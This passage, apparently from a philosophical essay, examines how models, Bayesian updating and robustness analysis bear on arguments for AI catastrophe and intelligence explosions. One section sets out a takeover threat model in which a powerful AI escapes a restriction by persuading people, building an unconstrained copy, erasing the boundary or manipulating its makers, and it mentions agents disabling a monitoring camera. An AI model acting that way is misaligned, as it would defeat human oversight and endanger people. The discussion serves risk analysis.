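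Now suppose the fence is 2.55 metres high. The record is 2.47 metres, so there is no horse to compare Joey with, and on Roca-Royes's account the buyer should remain agnostic. Scientists are often in this position. They may want to know whether a new virus could spread through a population in a certain way, but no similar virus has ever done so, and they can't release this one to find out. Sjölin Wirling suggests that they can build a model that resembles the population in the relevant respects and use it for comparison, as the buyer used Clover.

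The events in a model actually happen in it, so scientists learn about them by observation and not just by imagination. Building a model also takes more detail than imagining a situation, since anyone can picture a naturally purple cow without knowing any genetics. Two people who imagine the same situation may fill in the details differently, but if they run the same program, they can look at the same result and examine the assumptions that led to it.

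Which resemblances matter depends on the question. Engineers who use a physical scale model of San Francisco Bay to study a disturbance to its ecosystem need to get the salt levels, tides and river flows right, and can ignore surface tension.

Sjölin Wirling, following the philosopher Michael Weisberg, says we can compare a set of equations with a mathematical description of a bay. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that equations can't resemble a bay because they contain no salt. But somebody has to produce the description from measurements, so the comparison will only be as good as those measurements.

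Another objection is that philosophers started talking about possibility because toy models are too unlike their targets to support stronger claims. If a claim of possibility also needs resemblance, nothing seems to have been gained. Sjölin Wirling answers that such claims need some constraint, and that resemblance may be one of several, but leaves open how much resemblance they need and how that differs from what a claim about the actual world needs.

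Schelling's board shows why that question is hard. The residents' preferences obviously matter, but the shape of the board, which seems irrelevant, also affects the pattern that emerges if residents always want more integration and don't mind being in the minority. Nancy Cartwright used this result to challenge the model's reliability. Sugden replied that it rests on a quite different assumption about preferences from Schelling's. That seems right as a defence of Schelling, but it means we can't say whether the board's shape is a harmless detail until we know what the residents want.

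### Whether minimal models teach us anything

Roberto Fumagalli argued in 2015 that we cannot learn anything about real targets from minimal models. In this debate, minimal models are those that don't resemble the real world and don't follow accepted regularities. Learning from a model here means that studying it gives us good reason to become more or less confident of a claim about the world.

Fumagalli objects that defenders of these models never adequately explain which features of the models let us learn from them. A model's behaviour is no reason to revise a belief about the world unless something connects the model to the world, such as evidence that real people have the preferences in the model. But a model with such a connection is not minimal, and much of the reason to revise the belief comes from that evidence.

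The best reply comes from Schelling's 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, which Sugden quotes. Schelling thought that very simple demonstrations could discredit claims that begin with "It stands to reason that". His board looks little like a city, but it is a counterexample to the argument that segregation must reflect a wish for segregation because a pattern among people can only come from what those people want. Schelling adds that a claim discredited this way may still be true, even though it doesn't stand to reason.

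So Fumagalli is mostly right about targets. The board shows that an argument is bad, so only people who relied on that argument have to change their minds about cities. Economists give other reasons for valuing models that explore how concepts are related without drawing empirical conclusions. Sugden (2023) examines these reasons in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* and does not accept all of them.

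Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff review these proposals in a later chapter and find that they closely match strategies philosophers had already identified for justifying beliefs about possibility in general, and that they face some of the same challenges. So someone with a sketch of an AI risk can't cite an agreed theory of why models show what is possible, and it makes sense to test the sketch against several of the proposals.

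### The research loop under each account

In the two-part research loop, AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Suppose the model's author claims that this loop could compress five years of AI progress into one with the chips, data and staff that a leading AI company has today.

| Account | What it requires | Does the loop meet it? | What would change that |
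|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A correct account of what AI labour contributes, which still holds when other causes are present | Not yet | Trials that vary AI labour at several levels of computing power |
| Credibility | Assumptions that fit together and fit what we know about causes | Partly | Evidence that AI systems can carry out each step of the loop, and that each round makes the next one faster |
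| Universality | Evidence that the loop behaves on a large scale like systems we already understand | No | Several self-feeding research processes that grow in the same way despite different details |
| Similarity | A model that resembles AI companies in the respects that affect speed | For small speed-ups only | A model fitted to company records that correctly predicts later progress |
| Fumagalli's objection | Something that connects the model to real AI companies | Barely | Measurements in place of assumed values |

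Isolation fails here for the same reason as in the fertiliser example. A sketch that includes only AI labour may be accurate for a company with idle chips but wrong for one whose researchers already have to wait for chips to run experiments.

Credibility gets a "partly" because some of the loop is already visible at companies such as Anthropic, where AI leads part of the research. The rest of the verdict depends on whose judgement we trust. Grüne-Yanoff describes such judgements as driven by "empathy, understanding, and intuition". These are useful for Schelling's model, since most people know what it is like to be the odd one out at a table, but nobody knows what it is like to be one of a million copies of an AI researcher. There may also be an obstacle to rapid self-improvement that nobody has discovered yet, which would put us in the position of the readers of the ether story. People who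 find the loop incredible could be wrong too, because their intuitions come from research done by humans.

The most obvious candidate for a universality class is human history before the industrial age, when more people produced more ideas and better ideas fed more people. Some economists model that process with equations much like those for the research loop. But similar equations aren't enough to show that the two processes belong to the same class. That would take evidence that the differences between them don't matter, including the difference between feeding a larger population and manufacturing more chips.

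Under the similarity account, the answer depends on the size of the claimed gain. A company whose AI systems have measurably shortened its research projects is a reasonable counterpart for another company that hopes for a modest gain. Five years of progress in one year has no such real counterpart, so the author has to build one that includes the constraints that could slow the loop down. The two-part sketch has none of these constraints, so it leaves out something essential, as a model of San Francisco Bay would if it had no tides.

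The two-part sketch is not quite a minimal model in Fumagalli's narrow sense, because AI systems actually do some research. But the claim about five years of progress in one depends mainly on the second part of the loop, for which there is less evidence.

Even if the loop passed every test in the table, we would not know how probable it is. Sugden comes closest to offering a probability, because he thinks a credible model gives us reason to believe something about actual causes, but he puts no number on that reason and has no method for finding one. Two buyers could agree, after watching Clover and Milton, that Joey can clear 1.3 metres. But one might give him a 90% chance of doing it at a show on Saturday and the other 20%, because they disagree about the rider, the ground and whether Joey will be entered.

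## Work out how far the probability should move

Suppose someone becomes convinced that AI systems doing AI research could compress five years of progress into one. How much this should raise their probability of a catastrophe depends mostly on what they believed beforehand. Two people can accept the same proof and rightly change their estimates by different amounts, because one had thought its conclusion impossible and the other had already assumed it.

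### The most a possibility proof can do

Let q be the credence someone gives, before seeing the proof, to the claim that a mechanism can work. Let h be the risk of catastrophe if it can work, and h0 the risk if it can't, since a catastrophe might also come about in some other way. Before the proof, their overall risk is a weighted average:

risk before = qh + (1 − q)h0

Once they know that the mechanism can work, their estimate of the risk is h, so the proof has multiplied their earlier estimate by h / (qh + (1 − q)h0). Since (1 − q)h0 can't be negative, the denominator is at least qh, so the multiplier is at most 1/q. It reaches 1/q only when h0 is zero, meaning that this mechanism is the only route to the catastrophe.

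Here are some illustrative cases, all with h = 20%:

| Credence that the mechanism can work (q) | Risk if it can't (h0) | Risk before the proof | Risk after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 95% | 0 | 19% | 20% | 1.05 |

A possibility proof matters most to people who doubted that the mechanism could work. Someone who was already 95% sure of that learns almost nothing about the risk from the proof, however ingenious it is.

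The proof also doesn't change h. A critic might accept the proof but set h at 1%, because they think companies would notice a runaway loop and stop it. That critic's probability ends up at 1%, and any remaining disagreement with the forecaster is about h.

A proof usually shows something about how the mechanism works, which can raise or lower the estimated risk. A reader might give a 25% probability to a loop that can run away with a fixed stock of chips, 25% to one that can run away only if companies keep adding chips, and 50% to neither. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 32%, 8% and zero in those three cases, their overall estimate is 10%. A proof that the loop can run away, but only with ever more chips, should lower their estimate to 8%, even though it shows that a runaway loop is possible. If the proof shows that a fixed stock is enough, their estimate should rise to 32%.

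That last result is consistent with the rule. News can multiply a credence by at most one divided by the probability the reader gave the news beforehand. The reader had given this news a 25% chance, so it could multiply the credence by at most four.

A sketch rarely proves that anything is objectively possible, so it usually raises q without taking it to 100%. If a sketch moves q from 50% to 60%, with h at 20% and h0 at zero, the risk goes from 10% to 12%.

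### How easy was the sketch to invent?

The likelihood ratio for a sketch depends partly on how likely someone was to come up with one even if the risk isn't real. For AI risks, that is very likely, because many clever people have thought about the subject for years, they can leave gaps where they don't know the details, and few established facts could conflict with their story. The economist Robin Hanson has complained that new mechanisms are too easy to generate. If a plausible sketch would turn up with probability 0.95 when the risk is real and 0.90 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who started with a credence of 10% should then move to about 10.5%.

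The discount shrinks if we count only sketches in which engineers have demonstrated every step separately in a real system, rather than any plausible sketch. Perhaps there is a 40% chance that such a sketch would exist by now if the risk is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't. These numbers are invented too. Their ratio of 4 would raise a 10% credence to about 31%. The stricter standard lowers both probabilities, but only their ratio affects how far the credence moves.

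A sketch is also weaker evidence if its author adjusted it until it gave the desired result. Someone who tries twenty sets of assumptions and publishes the one that ends in an explosion has shown only that at least one set does so, which we could have expected beforehand. The relevant probability is the chance that at least one of the twenty attempts would produce an explosion, and it may be close to 1 whether or not the risk is real.

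### Failed searches and refuted sketches

If finding a sketch is evidence for a risk, failing to find one has to be evidence against it. With the numbers above, a search would fail with probability 0.05 if the risk is real and 0.10 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so a failed search would cut a credence of 10% to about 5.3%. A successful search would raise it by only half a percentage point, because success would be much less surprising than failure.

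Some people say that the lack of a detailed story shouldn't reassure us, because a machine far cleverer than we are would do something we can't foresee. If so, a search for a story is equally likely to fail whether or not the risk is real, and therefore equally likely to succeed. Anyone who takes this view should also give a detailed story no weight when someone finds one.

A failed search is weak evidence if hardly anyone looked, or if the problem was too hard for the people who did. Somebody in 1800 who tried to work out how a single bomb could destroy a city would have failed, because nobody knew about nuclear fission.

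Refuting a sketch is different from failing to find one. Watson's account of how cells make proteins turned out to be false, but cells do make proteins. Similarly, a refuted sketch of an AI risk may be repairable, in which case q falls by much less than the critic expects.

Even a refutation that covers every repaired version of the sketch only lowers the risk to h0. For someone with q = 50%, h = 20% and h0 = 18%, the risk falls from 19% to 18%. With h0 = 2%, it falls from 11% to 2%. Before assuming that a refutation should change the other side's estimate much, it helps to ask what risk they would estimate without the sketch. Some will say they have several other routes to the same outcome in mind.

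How much a successful objection should lower the total risk depends on whether those routes rely on the same assumption. Suppose three of them each have an even chance of being workable and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are. If the routes are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and refuting one lowers it to just under 10%. If instead all three are workable when AI systems come to pursue long-term goals of their own, and none is workable otherwise, the total is about the same, at 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³), or just under 14%. But in that case, showing that AI systems won't have such goals would eliminate the risk from all three routes.

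### Changing one's mind without new observations

Many arguments about AI risk contain no new facts. They rely on things the reader already knew, such as that AI systems write code, that better code makes better AI systems, and that companies are in a hurry. Such arguments still sometimes change readers' probability of the risk, and it isn't obvious that Bayes' rule allows this.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and it is now called the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein then found that general relativity accounted for the shift, and most people think this strongly supported the theory. But astronomers were already certain of the shift. If evidence E already has a probability of 1, then p(T | E) = p(T), so learning E can't change the probability of theory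 T.

The usual answer is that Einstein learned that his theory implied the shift. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have known this from the start, because such a reasoner knows every logical consequence of every theory, but real people don't. In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed treating "theory T implies evidence E" as a statement that a person can be unsure about and then learn. Philosophers now call this logical learning. Garber proved that someone can have coherent credences while unsure about such statements, and that learning one can raise their credence in T, but he didn't say when it should.

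Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap in the same year. His argument assumed that a theory becomes no less probable when we learn that it implies something definite about E, whether E or its opposite. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, objects that having such an implication is a good reason to work on a theory but a poor reason to believe it. A theory that makes a definite prediction has a greater risk of being wrong.

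Sprenger replaces the assumption with conditions that are easier to accept. One is that if T is false, learning that T implies E shouldn't change the probability of E. Suppose Steven has cancelled a ski trip, and then mentions that he would have bought a new winter jacket if he had gone. This gives us no reason to change our minds about whether he will buy a jacket. The other main condition is, roughly, that E shouldn't be almost certain if T is true but doesn't account for E. The probabilities here are those of a scientist who understands the theories but doesn't yet have the full record of observations. With the full record, E would be certain and the problem would return.

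The size of the update is easiest to see in a special case. Let r be the probability, before anyone does the calculation, that T will turn out to imply E. Let e be the probability of E if T is true but doesn't imply it. If the discovery of the implication wouldn't by itself favour T or its rivals, then Sprenger's equations multiply the odds on T by

1 / (r + (1 − r)e)

With r = 0.25 and e = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.5, and a credence of 20% rises to about 38%. With r = 0.9, the multiplier is less than 1.09 and the credence rises only to about 21%. The multiplier on the odds can never exceed 1/r, so the gain again depends on how surprising the news is. If somebody built the theory to fit the evidence, r and the multiplier are both 1. Sprenger also concludes that a theory gets no support from explaining what its author designed it to explain.

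Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson offered a related solution in 2015, which compares whether a theory explains the evidence with whether its best competitor does. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that their solution and Sprenger's are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson goes further in *Putting on the Garber Style?* and denies that any Garber-style approach can solve the problem, though he thinks there is an ordinary Bayesian solution. The dispute is over how to represent what happened to Einstein, and nobody in it thinks he should have ignored his calculation.

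Sketches of AI risk fit this picture imperfectly. General relativity explained something that astronomers had already seen, while a sketch of an AI catastrophe describes something that hasn't happened. What the reader usually learns is that some premises imply the outcome, and that puts a different kind of pressure on their credences. If someone gives the premises a joint credence of 30% and then sees that they imply the outcome, they can't coherently leave the outcome at 10%. They must raise it to at least 30%, lower their credence in the premises, or do some of each. The logic doesn't tell them which. (Getting the joint credence by multiplying the probabilities of many steps brings its own problems.)

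An argument with no new facts can reasonably change someone's mind, especially if they hadn't worked through the consequences of their beliefs. A reader who has thought about the research loop for ten years has probably done that already. Working through the details can also lower someone's probability, for example if they write down the equations for a loop they expected to produce explosive growth and find that the growth dies out.

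### When nobody can find an alternative

Another argument that uses no new observations starts from scientists' failure to find an alternative theory. Physicists believed for decades that a Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass, although no experiment had detected the Higgs boson. They were confident partly because nobody could find another theory that fitted the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when such a failure is evidence for the existing theory.

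Their answer goes through the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If there are few, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right. Failing to find an alternative suggests that there are few, and so indirectly supports the theory. "Right" here means consistent with past and future observations. Dawid and colleagues prove that the failure always gives some support if these conditions hold:

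1. Once we know how many alternatives there are, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is for the people working on it.
3. A failure doesn't become more likely as the number of alternatives grows, or less likely as the problem gets harder.
4. The theory doesn't become more likely to be right as the number of alternatives grows.
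5. The number is uncertain, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes both a failure and the truth of the theory more likely.

The theorem still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) shows that another form of the theorem holds without the second condition.

However, scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory may support it very little, because a hard problem would also explain the failure. Suppose a theory has an 80% chance of being right if it has no alternatives and a 20% chance if it has many, and we think there is a 30% chance that it has none. The theory's probability then starts at 38%. Suppose also that, if there are many alternatives, scientists will fail to find one 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it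 is hard. If we were 80% sure the problem was easy, a failure would raise the theory's probability from 38% to 57%. If we were 90% sure it was hard, a failure would raise it only to 41%.

Dawid and colleagues suggest using a field's record to decide which of these situations we are in. If similar theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, there probably weren't many alternatives to them, since scientists would otherwise have been lucky to pick the right one so often. Particle physics has such a record. Critics say the argument is significant only with specially chosen priors. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the priors it needs are plausible in a successful research field. Philosophy has no record of empirical tests, and Dawid and colleagues admit that they can't measure the argument's strength there.

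Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, use a similar idea to solve Glymour's problem. They argue that old evidence supports a theory when we become more confident that the theory is the only explanation for that evidence. On this account, Einstein's calculation helped because it made general relativity look like the only explanation for Mercury's orbit.

Both sides of the AI debate use similar arguments. Some worried researchers say there is probably no reliable way to control a machine much cleverer than its makers, because nobody has found one. Some sceptics say there is probably no convincing route from today's systems to a catastrophe, for the same reason. But both problems may be hard, and people haven't been working on them for long. We also have no record of how similar forecasts turned out, so we can't tell how much the failure to find an answer should count.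 Each argument deserves some weight, but the shift should probably be closer to the three points in the example than to the nineteen.

In the Higgs case, physicists were confident of the general mechanism but not of any particular version of it. They knew there could be one Higgs field or several. Similarly, someone who finds no alternative to the general idea that AI will speed up research has no reason yet to trust any particular set of equations for it.

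### When several models agree

People who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion can point to many models of one, with different equations and authors. Scientists generally trust a result more when they can get it in several ways, and checking for this is called robustness analysis. How much evidence the agreement provides depends on what the models have in common.

The population biologist Richard Levins argued for this kind of checking in 1966. He recommended building several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any particular simplification.

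Philosophers' favourite example is the Volterra principle, which says that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave relatively more prey. It follows from the Lotka–Volterra equations. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators:

change in prey = αx − βxy

change in predators = −γy + δxy

Both populations are steady when x = γ/δ and y = α/β. With α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that means 50 prey and 10 predators. A poison that kills 0.2 of each population per unit of time lowers α to 0.8 and raises γ to 0.7. The steady numbers become 70 prey and 8 predators, so the poison helps the prey by killing their predators.

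These equations assume that prey can't hide and that predators never get full. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman showed that the principle still holds when modellers change assumptions of this kind, and even in simulations that track individual animals. Weisberg thinks results like this justify a conditional claim, called a robust theorem: other things being equal, if predators and prey affect each other in this way, a general poison will favour the prey. A biologist has to study a particular lake to find out whether its predators and prey affect each other in this way.

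Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend robustness analysis but agree that it can't replace empirical tests. They think it makes sense only when the shared assumptions are reasonably realistic, and that it improves the inference from those assumptions to the result. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, treats it as a form of logical learning. When modellers derive the principle without assuming that prey can't hide, they learn that this assumption wasn't needed, and they should become more confident that the result comes from the assumptions they kept.

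Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, in *Buyer beware* (2011), argue that philosophers have greatly exaggerated the value of robustness analysis, and that it is a way of discovering hypotheses, not of confirming them. They object that modellers replace a few false assumptions and leave the rest. In one of their examples, someone modelling how forests change checked what happened if new trees didn't immediately replace dead ones, but didn't check his other false assumptions. Odenbaugh, in *Robustness Redux*, turns the objection into a dilemma. If the replacement assumption is true, we could have used it from the start and didn't need robustness analysis. If it is false, the result still rests on a false assumption.

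Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that no model ever gets rid of all its false assumptions, so requiring one to do so would rule out every model. This seems right. Two false assumptions can also be more informative than one if they are false in unrelated ways. Economists who model where industries cluster sometimes assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, and sometimes that a fraction of the goods melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Neither assumption is true, but if clusters appear under both, they probably don't result from either one.

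Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's other objection, that the models aren't independent, is more serious for AI. If three models each have a 20% chance of being misleading, and their faults are independent, the chance that all three are misleading is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they also share an assumption that has a 15% chance of being false, and all three are misleading when it is false, that chance rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.008, or about 16%. Adding more models with the same assumption can't bring it below 15%.

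Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that modellers compete, so they have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. But they accept that robustness analysis won't help if a whole field builds on core assumptions it never questions. They don't think economics or biology is in this state. The worry applies more strongly to the study of intelligence explosions, because that field is much younger and smaller and many of its models come from people who know one another's work.

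But complete independence may be the wrong requirement. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives the example of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He wondered whether this was peculiar to one plant, so he tried pollen from others. He then tried inorganic materials, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out that something alive was causing the motion. These experiments were very similar and could have shared many faults, but each one eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Schupbach thinks agreement is valuable for this reason, in models as well as in experiments.

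Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that the account carries over so easily to models. Brown's grains moved in the real world, and the motion of molecules explained why. Agreement among several models is a fact about the models. The real world can explain that agreement only if the models are good guides to the real world, which is often the point in dispute.

Harris uses two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder to show that agreement can add a lot of evidence or none. In one room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so after hearing the first person, a detective learns nothing by asking the others. In the other room, only one person saw the murder, and the detective doesn't know who. Suppose this room holds four people, there are ten equally likely suspects, and the three people who saw nothing guess at random.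 If the first person names a certain suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 10% to 32.5%. If the others name the same suspect one after another, it rises to 55%, then 77.5%, then 100%. At most one of these people can be the witness, so in a sense they contradict one another, but their agreement is still excellent evidence.

Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that agreement among models can confirm a hypothesis in the same way as agreement among experiments, and that how strongly it does so depends on the same factors. The second room supports this view, because the agreement there is valuable even though most of the people know nothing. But it is valuable only because the detective knows that one of them saw the murder. If none of them had, their four matching guesses would be a coincidence.

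If five models of the research loop use different equations for how quickly discoveries get harder, and all five produce an explosion, that is good reason to think the explosion doesn't depend on any one of those equations. But if all five also treat research as a single quantity, so that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, their agreement doesn't test that assumption. Someone who doubts it would learn more from one new model that drops it than from another five that keep it. If the new model produced no explosion, the agreement among the other five would mainly reflect the assumption they shared.

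## Check that the sketch contains what the argument depends on

A model can only test an argument if it contains the things that the argument depends on. Suppose a researcher puts an artificial agent in a small simulated world to find out whether it will do anything catastrophic, and it doesn't. The worry might have been unfounded, or the simulated world might have contained nobody to harm. Some of the best-known drawings and thought experiments about AI risk also lack something that the arguments built on them depend on.

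### A rocket aimed at the Moon

Kovarik and colleagues explain the idea with an invented dispute. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it is pointed at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They agree to settle the question with a model, and then have to choose one.

An accurate model of the flight might need mathematics that neither of them knows. But they can test Bob's argument with a much cruder model, as long as it includes the direction of the rocket, the direction of the Moon, the Moon's movement, and the time the rocket takes to reach the place where the Moon used to be. A model with a stationary Moon can't test the argument, however well it describes the engine.

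A model in which the Moon moves but has no width is also inadequate, though that is easier to overlook. The real Moon travels about one kilometre per second and has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at where the Moon's centre is at launch will hit the Moon if it arrives within roughly half an hour. To cover 384,000 kilometres in that time, it would have to average more than 200 kilometres per second. The Apollo missions took about three days, so Bob's argument looks sound. This calculation leaves out gravity and the atmosphere, but it includes everything Bob mentioned. It can't rule out that the rocket lands for a reason he didn't mention, such as a mid-course correction.

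This check works best for rejecting models. If a premise of the argument is about something the model lacks, you can't use the model to test that premise. A model that contains everything the argument depends on may still be a bad one.

### A world in which an AI could cause extinction

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a hospital judged on its waiting times may start turning away difficult patients. Kovarik and colleagues consider the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the claim that almost any goal we could specify would lead to human extinction if something pursued it to the extreme. They call it weak because it applies only in the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and real systems may never reach that limit. They take no position on whether it is true.

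The argument they examine has four premises:

1. Any goal we write down will be imperfect, because it is hard to define things like happiness or being alive in terms of basic physics.
2. An AI with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their surroundings. People might also object to the disruption, which would give the AI a reason to remove them first.
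4. Restrictions on a powerful enough AI will fail, because the world offers many ways around them.

To illustrate the last premise, they imagine a powerful robot whose makers have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could talk a person into acting for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, rub out the chalk, or find a way to manipulate people that its makers never thought of.

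Each premise adds a requirement for any model used to test the argument. Whatever the premises, the modeller must also have at least tried to be accurate.

| What the model needs | Why the argument depends on it | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Human concerns that are not basic elements of the world | If "harm" were a basic element, anyone could forbid it in one line | A game where the agent's two actions are labelled "help" and "harm" |
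| Surroundings that the agent can change or dismantle | The agent is supposed to use them as resources | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| An outcome that represents human extinction | This is the argument's conclusion | CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where the worst outcome is a crash |
| At least one of the four ways around restrictions | Otherwise a rule would be enough to contain the agent | An imagined replica of Earth inside the building game Minecraft |
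| An attempt at accuracy | Otherwise the result has no bearing on the real world | Chess, if someone uses it to study a medieval war |

Each way around a restriction also requires certain features in the environment. An agent can't get other people to act for it in The Sims, a game about simulated households, because the characters are too inflexible to be persuaded of anything, but it could in Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, if it played against clever humans. In Core War, where programs fight over a virtual computer, an agent can copy itself. In many thought experiments about an AI with a fixed goal, the goal is outside the simulated universe, so the AI can't tamper with it.

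To prove anything about such a world, experts would also have to be able to find a near-best strategy for each goal and show that it is near-best. They can do this for some forms of poker but not for the real world. Kovarik and colleagues don't treat this as essential, because a world that is too complicated to solve can still be useful for experiments. But they worry that each of the other requirements makes a model harder to solve, so a model that meets all of them may be far too complex for proof. Experiments, in turn, might require building ever more powerful AI. Current scientific methods could then be unable to show whether the risk is real.

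This worry supports neither side, because the search for a proof would fail whether or not the risk is real. Results from models that lack an essential feature also support neither side. For example, an agent that behaves well in Gather Town had no opportunity to dismantle anything, and an agent that presses a button labelled "harm" hasn't misunderstood what people want.

Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into parts and studying each with a simpler model. For instance, one could test whether agents learn to disable a camera that limits them, in a world with no people in it. This seems promising, and it suggests that their requirement about extinction is stricter than it has to be. If a model showed an agent using up all the oxygen, we would know what happens to people without modeling it. The model only has to cover the premises that our other knowledge doesn't. But somebody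 then has to show that the parts fit together, because an agent that disables a camera in a small world may be unable to do anything similar in a large one.

### What the staircase contains

Tim Urban's 2015 Wait But Why essay uses the staircase of intelligence to support some dramatic claims. Urban argues that a chimp can become familiar with a skyscraper but will never understand that humans built it, and that a machine two steps above us would be equally far beyond our understanding, even if it tried to explain itself. A machine near the top would be to us as we are to ants. In an intelligence explosion, a machine might take years to climb from the chimp's step to the next, but only hours per step once it was two steps above us, and by ten steps above us it might be climbing four steps every second.

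Urban's drawing only ranks minds, and the years, hours and seconds come from his text. He could use the same drawing if the machine took a century to climb each step, or if it stopped one step above us and was harmless. A reader who becomes more worried after seeing the drawing is probably responding to the text around it, which is where any evidence would be.

Urban also says that there is no way to know what a superintelligent machine would do or what the consequences would be for us. He then suggests, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that its arrival is likely to bring our species either extinction or immortality. If the height of the staircase made the consequences unknowable, it couldn't also support that forecast.

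Bostrom draws intelligence as a line instead of a staircase. According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. In a talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, Bostrom described how AI would move along this line. It reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and the village idiot after more still. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a famous physicist.

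Yudkowsky's line on Read the Sequences represented distances between brain designs. It supports Bostrom's timetable only if a small difference in design takes little time to cross, and the evidence for that is poor. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses data collected by the researcher Katja Grace, which show that in field after field, computers took decades to get from the level of a mediocre human to that of a genius. Grace suggests that people with nearly identical brains differ so much because they carry different harmful mutations. Similarly, two cars of the same model can perform very differently if one has a damaged engine.

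Yudkowsky said in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to cross this range. Some of his defenders reply that general-purpose AI systems are crossing it in a few years, which is still fast. That may be true, but a few years would give people much more chance to learn from their mistakes than a few moments would. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* states that the width of the human range determines how long we have between AI useful enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to threaten our existence.

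### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, rejects the scale in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but nobody has a measurement that would settle the order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

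Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more careful version of the objection. They consider a system's intelligence more general if it can use information to reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of surroundings. One could score a system on many kinds of tasks and combine the scores, but the result would depend on how much weight each task gets. Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, and a human scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the AI is ahead by 60 to 55. If planning counts twice as much as mathematics, the human is ahead by about 57 to 50. They think any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

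They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few humans would make. This doesn't make them sceptics about AI. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very capable, just as intelligent people still fall for optical illusions. And an AI that scores highly on an IQ test may lack the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in humans.

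The weights don't matter if one system is better at everything. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. A major-league player is better than the post's author at all of them, and so is a better centre fielder. Similarly, an AI that scored 90 in mathematics and 80 in planning would beat the human in the last example whatever the weights. So Kelly is wrong to call "smarter than humans" meaningless, although the phrase may not apply to a system with some serious weaknesses.

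AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* argues that an AI wouldn't have to be better than humans at everything. Chimps may be better than us at a few mental tasks, but humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimps survive because we let them. The newsletter quotes a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which "proves" that no machine could be larger than a human because largeness might mean height, weight or volume. The joke works because we can easily see that a cargo ship is larger than a person. The parody is less helpful for comparing a tall, thin machine with a short, heavy one, and comparing current AI systems with humans is more like that.

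Another defence of the scale is that abilities tend to improve together, so a single number can describe the overall trend. The 2025 forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives the counterexample of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One reader replied that another model, o3, got this right. Another expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would describe the change reasonably well. The post's author still disagreed. Both could be right, since a number that summarises ten years of progress well may still be a bad guide to whether this year's system can do a particular task.

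### Which arguments need the scale

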